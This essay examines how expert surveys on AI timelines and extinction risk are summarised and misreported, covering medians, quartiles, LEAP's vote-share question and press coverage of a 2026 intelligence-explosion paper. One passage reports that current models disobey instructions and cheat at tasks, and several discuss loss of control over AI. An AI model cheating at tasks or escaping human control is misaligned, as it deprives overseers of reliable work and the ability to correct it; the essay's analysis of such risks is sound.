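Conditions can matter just as much in a single expert's forecast. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose someone who agreed with him saw a 60% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and thought the risk would then be 10%. Her overall estimate would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%.

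### Reporting the spread

Quartiles are the simplest addition to a median. A quarter of the answers fall below the lower quartile and three-quarters fall below the upper one, so the middle half lies between them. For the ten researchers at the start of this section, the quartiles are 1% and 20%. A fair one-sentence summary would be that the median was 5%, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 20%, and four in ten researchers gave at least 10%.

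LEAP's forecasts about mathematics show how a median can hide wide disagreement. In 2025 members gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000, of which mathematicians had solved one. The experts' median was 60%, but about a quarter of them gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

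The LEAP paper describes these groups as giving "<30%" and ">81%", but the quartiles show only that at least a quarter of respondents gave 30% or less and at least a quarter gave 81% or more. The forecasts may be out of date, since OpenAI published a collection of AI-produced mathematics on 6 October 2026.

A summary needs to describe the forecast event as carefully as the numbers. In ESPAI's 2023 round, researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem within 27 years. That is later than LEAP's forecast suggests, but LEAP's question also counted AI that substantially helped human mathematicians solve one.

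Sometimes the quartiles show that experts disagree about the direction of a change as well as its size. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, but the lower quartile was a fall of 4% and the upper quartile was a rise of 5%. The summary "experts expect slight growth" would omit that at least a quarter of them expected a fall of 4% or more.

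A low quartile can also support a firmer conclusion than the median. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from an estimate of about 4% for late 2024, and gave a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. Someone planning training courses could rely more confidently on the figure reaching 9% than on it reaching 18%.

Another problem with medians is that they may not add up to 100% when people divide 100% among several outcomes. Suppose three experts consider slow, moderate and rapid progress. One gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, another 10%, 80% and 10%, and the third 10%, 10% and 80%. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. Means always add up to 100%, which is why the LEAP researchers use them for questions of this type. ESPAI's median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome comes from such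 a question, so it and the medians for the other outcomes may not add up to 100%.

Results by group can reveal disagreement that a combined figure hides, as long as the organisers report more than one question. Superforecasters, for example, gave the lowest forecast of three groups on one question and the highest on another. They expected driverless taxis to have a share of 8% in 2030, while the public expected 12% and experts 20%. But they expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the public expected 15% and experts 25%.

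Grouping experts can also rule out an explanation for their disagreement. When the LEAP researchers compared the four professions, 32 of 408 comparisons (8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people in the same profession.

A confidence interval shows how precisely a survey estimates an average, not how widely respondents disagree. ESPAI's charts show a narrow band of this kind around the averaged curve. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues warn readers not to take this as a sign of growing agreement. Adamczewski calculated the band that would contain 95% of individual curves, and it covered almost the entire chart.

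He recommends shading the middle half of the curves instead, and giving two dates rather than one. For the merged question, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. He adds that the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. This is harder to fit into a headline than "2047", but a reader could not mistake it for a consensus.

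### Whether policy should use such numbers

Some critics think that better summaries would not make these probabilities fit for use. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters of extinction through AI have no record of similar events and no theory like the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path, so their estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers.

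This objection applies to only one kind of forecast. Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP paper, whose forecasts are mostly about events that will be checked within a few years.

Grace answers the general form of this criticism in AI Impacts' FAQ, treating it as a worry that people will misinterpret the results or take them too seriously, rather than as a fault in the survey. Her main reply is again that AI policy already relies on guesses. She agrees that trustworthy quantitative models would be better where they exist. They don't seem to exist yet for human-level AI. Her paper with colleagues lists several models whose median dates run from 2052 to later than 3000, a wider spread than the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

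The ten estimates show where each side is right. Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting only if the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. The median estimate of 5% is below that threshold and the mean of 16.4% is above it, so the decision would depend on which of the two is used. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But a cheaper safeguard that is worth adopting whenever the risk exceeds 0.05% would be justified on all ten estimates, so Grace's guesses are useful for that decision even if none of them is accurate.

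An official can ask how high the risk would have to be to justify a policy, then count how many experts give estimates above and below that figure. If nearly all the estimates are on one side, the experts' disagreement hardly matters for the decision. If the estimates are evenly split, the survey can't settle the question, and the official needs other reasons for the decision.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners plan responses to an attack without first agreeing on its probability. They also point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a government judge whether a particular policy would change that chance, and they recommend asking experts for forecasts under different policies.

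This approach avoids false precision, but it still requires rough probabilities. No government can prepare for every imaginable future, so it has to judge which ones are likely enough to spend money on. The approach works best when the preparations can wait for evidence. With the two camps, for example, a government could plan now for AI that arrives around 2030 and agree in advance which signs would make it carry out those plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest one such sign, an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without human help.

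## How the findings are reported

Most people learn about an expert survey from a headline. By then, the organisers have reduced thousands of answers to a few statistics, a reporter has picked one, and an editor has fitted it into a dozen words. Each step loses a little detail, and the result can be a claim that few of the experts would recognise.

### "A 5% chance" of extinction

The results of ESPAI's 2023 round came out in January 2024. Scientific American describes that month's headlines as variations on one theme, that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. An example is Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. This is how the number got there:

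| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | The probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit |
| Answers | 1,321 separate probabilities, the middle 90% of them between 0% and 70% |
| Summary | A median of 5% |
| Headline | Researchers say there's a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction |

The respondents answered separately, and many gave figures far from 5%, so the phrase "Researchers say there's a 5% chance" wrongly suggests a joint finding. The headline also left out that the 5% included disempowerment, so readers could take the whole figure as the chance that everyone dies.

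Gizmodo made a further change in its first sentence, presenting the 5% as the chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% came from a different version of the question, and the version about losing control had a median of 10%.

Some of the article's other errors made researchers look less worried than they were. Gizmodo wrote in a caption that "some researchers" put the chance of loss of control at 10% or higher, when 51% of those asked had done so. It also wrote that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a non-zero chance, but 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the share giving it a non-zero chance was probably a good deal higher.

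VentureBeat reported that respondents to the same survey saw "at least a 10% chance" of severe disempowerment or even extinction, which attributed to the whole group an answer that only about half of them gave. If 49 of 100 researchers answer 1% and the other 51 answer 10%, about half see at least a 10% chance, but the group as a whole does not. Later in the article, VentureBeat correctly attributed the view to roughly half of the respondents, though it changed "at least 10%" to "greater than 10%".

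VentureBeat also called respondents "close to evenly split" on whether AI's effects would be good or bad, because 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones and 58% saw a nontrivial chance of extremely bad ones. The two shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% of respondents held both views.

Scientific American explained the median correctly, writing that half of respondents gave 5% or more. But its headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, went beyond its evidence. The subheading said only that the survey "may have been biased", and the critics in the article objected to the questions, the funding and the sample. None offered a better estimate of the risk, without which readers can't tell whether the survey exaggerated it.

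### "Half of researchers" and a 10% chance

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI is older, and goes back to the 2022 round. Grace published a preliminary report the day after that survey closed, with three results on the subject:

| Question in 2022 | Median | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | 10% | |
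| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances in general | 5% | |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as an example | 5% | 48% gave at least 10%, and 25% gave 0% |

The claim matches the first question, except that it omits disempowerment and the cause. Fewer than 170 people answered that question, so "half of AI researchers" referred to about 80 people. With so few answers, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, too wide to show whether the share was above or below half.

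On the general question, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less. Grace called the higher median for loss of control, 10%, "weirdly more" than the general one, and warned that the difference might mean little. Anyone who repeated the 10% without the 5% omitted that warning. A writer who wanted to reassure people could have been just as selective by reporting that a quarter of AI researchers saw no chance of an extremely bad outcome.

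Campaigners shorten results too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, writes that 53% of respondents in 2023 thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The organisers had asked whether an argument for such an explosion was broadly correct. The median respondent chose "about even chance", and the 53% presumably includes everyone who chose that answer or a higher one. The argument, as the institute itself quotes it, is that a feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times faster, so a researcher can accept it and still doubt that this will happen.

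### A vote share published as a probability

In the first wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually say that each description best matched what had happened. The experts' average prediction was 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

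An election shows the mistake. Suppose an analyst expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote in a two-person race. If her forecasts are usually within a couple of points (errors with a standard deviation of 2 points), the candidate has about a 99% chance of winning. If they are less reliable (a standard deviation of 10 points), the chance is about 69%. She predicts the same vote share in both cases, and neither chance is 55%.

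Two hypothetical LEAP members, Hana and Jonas, both answer 30% for "rapid". Hana is certain that 30% of the panel will vote for "rapid" and 70% for "moderate". Jonas thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone will vote for "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody will. Jonas therefore sees a 30% chance that the panel will call progress rapid, while Hana sees no chance of it. Readers therefore can't tell from an average of such answers how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

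Online critics raised this objection within days. One asked how a respondent should answer if they saw a 51% chance of an unmistakable explosion of progress and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress. The most likely vote for "rapid" would be 100%, but the expected vote would be 51%, and it was unclear which figure the institute wanted.

One of the LEAP researchers, writing unofficially, defended the question. He said that asking about the panel's later verdict let the organisers score and reward the answers, and he thought a large group's judgement was good enough to read the result as the probability that a scenario would best match reality. The result can be read as a probability if everyone answers with an average, as Jonas did, but it is the probability that a randomly chosen panellist will choose "rapid". The announcement had presented it as a forecast about AI.

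By 2 December the institute had rewritten both the paper and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* still contained the error in April 2026, saying that experts gave rapid progress "only a 23% chance of actually happening".

The critics also complained that the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Experts had no option for less progress, so one who expected almost no change after 2025 could only predict votes for "slow".

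One critic described the slow scenario as nearly artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is an exaggeration. Its AI systems rarely solve difficult problems in new ways, and people still have to heavily rewrite the novels they produce. A LEAP researcher replied that the slow scenario can be the "best match" for even slower futures, and that some people thought it had already come true. He added that more scenarios would have made the survey more tiring.

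This is a fair defence of the question, but it doesn't justify summarising the slow scenario as merely "a useful assisting technology". A reader of that summary would not have guessed how much AI could do in the slow scenario. The institute could test whether the lack of a lower option affected the answers by giving a random half of the panel a fourth description, "little change since 2025".

### Convenient contrasts

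Gizmodo compared the 23% with predictions by the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Elon Musk had said that it would almost certainly exceed all human intelligence combined by 2030. The two men were predicting different events, and neither event is the same as LEAP's rapid scenario. Gizmodo also concluded that most of the experts disagreed with the company heads, but an average predicted vote can't show that.

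The institute had drawn similar contrasts in its own announcement, which said company leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. One of its four examples was Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but in August 2025 he had given a later range, saying AGI might come in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The institute also compared Amodei's remark that AI *could* raise unemployment to 10–20% with its median expert's forecast that white-collar employment would grow by 2%. Someone who expects modest growth but sees a 15% chance of mass unemployment would agree with both statements.

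A later LEAP forecast is better evidence that the experts and the leaders disagree. The median expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI, assuming that most of the panel will agree this century that AGI exists. LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding, but this probably does not explain the whole difference between that date and the leaders' dates.

Other writers have set AI researchers against people who warn of extinction. Karanam writes that "only 3%" of respondents to the University College London (UCL) survey were most worried about existential risk, and calls this "a clear corrective to the media hype". The word "only" suggests that other worries were common, but the most frequent one, malicious use, reached just 10.6%. The same respondents also chose harms from a list, and those results were very different:

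| Harm | Wrote it as their one greatest worry | Chose it from a list |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 8.8% | 77% |
| Misuse of personal data | 4.0% ("privacy") | 65% |
| Cybercrime | 1.2% ("security") and 0.9% ("fraud") | 59% |

In response to an open question, 4% of AI researchers mentioned privacy, while 65% chose it as a concern from a list. The categories do not match exactly, but they are close enough to show that it would be misleading to report that only 4% worry about privacy. The 3% for existential risk comes from the same open question and needs the same caution.

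Karanam's grouping of the answers also widens the contrast. She combines four labels (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) to report that nearly 25% of answers concerned how people use AI, but she counts existential risk separately from alignment and control. She also calls existential risk a "long-term, speculative scenario", although the definition used to classify the answers covers any catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI and includes no time frame.

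In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This figure is just as easy to misuse. A writer could cite it alongside Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 as proof that three-quarters of researchers reject such dates, although the survey question did not include a date.

### One paper, several stories

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems that automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Their paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, was published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity.

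The paper's summary is alarming but hedged. Chan and colleagues write that "preliminary evidence suggests" an explosion could happen, and that "some experts think" AI systems could fully automate the research within a few years. They also call such an acceleration potentially the most consequential technological development in history, and want governments to prepare urgently. Reporters therefore did not invent the alarm, but they kept different amounts of the doubt:

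| Outlet | Emphasis of the headline | Automation of months-long research projects |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | AI pioneers warn of an intelligence explosion | Not mentioned |
| The Next Web | Famous researchers and company scientists warn of an explosion | "Some tentative extrapolations" point to mid-2028 |
| Exame (Brazil) | The pace of AI could become uncontrollable within years | Projections in the paper point to mid-2028 |
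| iNews24 (South Korea) | An intelligence explosion threatens humanity | The researchers think it could mostly happen within two years |

In the Axios article *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) first writes that, according to the paper, self-improving models "will create" an explosion. Readers who stopped after the first few paragraphs would have missed his later report that the authors consider one "far from certain", and his list of obstacles such as limited computing power, diminishing returns and long training runs. But the list may reassure readers too much, because the paper's summary suggests that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks.

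Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close* (The Next Web), keeps the word "tentative" and makes clear that the authors wrote on their own behalf, not their employers'. She reports that a loss of control could, "at the extreme", lead to extinction.

Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) has a more dramatic headline than Stan's, but the article is detailed. It reports that the explosion has not begun, that current models still disobey instructions and cheat at tasks, and that training a large model takes at least three months. It also includes the authors' view that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point.

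iNews24's account is the least cautious of the four. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, turns the tentative extrapolations into the researchers' own judgement and mentions none of the obstacles. Where Stan and Exame have "marginalisation or extinction" as the extreme result of losing control, 정 has only extinction. The milder alternative disappeared here just as disempowerment did in January 2024.

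Another South Korean newspaper went further with the headline *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* (최, 2026), which amounts to "if intelligence explodes, humanity perishes", though the article describes this as an extreme case. The headline leaves out what would have to go wrong between an intelligence explosion and extinction, such as people losing control of the systems.

A Chinese headline left out a different condition. 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, announces that a year of today's AI progress may in future take only five weeks. As the article explains, this depends on AI doing all the research and on a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. In a simple model, *r* is the number of times AI researchers' output doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before:

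| Value of *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter |

Progress therefore speeds up only if *r* is above 1. According to 董, the paper cites central estimates from about 1.2 to 1.9, based on past data from three areas of AI research. If such returns continued after full automation, the pace could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and what had been a year's progress would then take roughly five weeks. The headline includes the word "may" but doesn't mention full automation or the returns to research.

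Some outlets reported the paper second-hand. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* relies on The Guardian, and *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, cites Axios as its source for the authors' doubts. InfoCom's readers might not have seen those doubts if Axios had left them out.

HotNews.ro adds that Yann LeCun, who is often named with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, took no part in the paper. Like the signers of an open letter, the 22 authors are not a sample of AI researchers.

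Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere* is the most careful of these accounts. It describes the evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect, and notes that Anthropic's observations about its own research do not independently confirm the paper's hypotheses. Several reports repeated the paper's most quoted figure, that AI's share of research done at Anthropic with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, without such a warning.

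### How old the answers are

News reports usually give the date of publication, but opinions belong to the date when people answered.

| Survey | Answers collected | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022, preliminary report | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 4 August 2022 | 1 day |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 months |
| UCL, first report | June and July 2024 | March 2025 | 8 months |
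| UCL, paper | June and July 2024 | March 2026 | 20 months |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | September 2026 | 21 months |

A long delay in publishing a survey can make old opinions look as recent as new ones. ESPAI's finding that 34% of researchers preferred slower progress appeared in September 2026, and the Cybernews poll in which 55% wanted to slow or pause development appeared in October. Someone who read both that autumn could think they contradicted each other, although the two groups had answered nearly two years apart.

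Writers often leave out the date of the fieldwork or get it wrong. Gizmodo wrote in its article on the 5% that researchers had conducted the study in December, but it had closed two months earlier. Karanam, writing in October 2025, describes in the present tense what worries AI researchers and doesn't mention that they answered in the summer of 2024.

Publishing quickly can also lead to errors, but they can be small. Grace told readers that the results in her August 2022 report were preliminary, and the organisers later had to move its main date by only one year.

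### Effects on readers

It is unclear how much any of this changes what readers believe. Field's experiment with short readings can't answer that question, because most of his participants were researchers and none of the texts reported how much experts agree.

Researchers could test the effect of reporting by showing one survey result in different forms to randomly chosen groups of newspaper readers. One group would read that "researchers say there's a 5% chance" of extinction, and a second that half of researchers gave at least 5%. A third would read the same as the second, plus the fact that answers ran from 0% to 70%. Everyone would then estimate what a typical researcher thinks, how much researchers agree, and how large the risk is. If the first group thought that nearly all researchers had answered 5%, the usual headline would be misleading people about the survey. The groups' estimates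 of the risk would show whether the wording also affects readers' own views. Learning that experts disagree might make readers less worried, because nobody seems to know, or more worried, because some experts gave 70%.

### What a report needs to state

AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional body, requires its members to disclose who paid for and ran a survey, the exact question wording, the population, how they recruited the sample, the fieldwork dates, the number of respondents, and any weighting. AAPOR wrote these rules for researchers, but journalists can use them as a checklist. If a survey's organisers haven't published the wording or the dates, that is a reason to give the result less prominence.

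Forecasts by experts need some further details, because a probability is easier to misread than a yes or no:

| Detail | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The full event, including any "or" | Reporting disempowerment as extinction |
| The period and any conditions | Presenting "if AGI arrives" as "when AGI arrives" |
| The number who answered that question | Presenting about 80 people as half of a survey |
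| What the number measures | Publishing a predicted vote share as a probability |
| The statistic and the spread | Turning a median into a joint verdict |
| How the group came together | Treating a paper's authors or a letter's signers as a sample |

These details fit in a few sentences. A report in January 2024 could have read: "In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published AI research, and 14% replied. Of the 1,321 who answered a question about whether AI would one day cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, half put the chance at 5% or more. Most answers were between 0% and 70%. Funders included Open Philanthropy, which also supports work on AI risk."

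A headline is short, but it can still describe the result correctly. "Half of AI researchers polled see at least 5% risk AI ends or disempowers humanity" is only three words longer than Gizmodo's headline.
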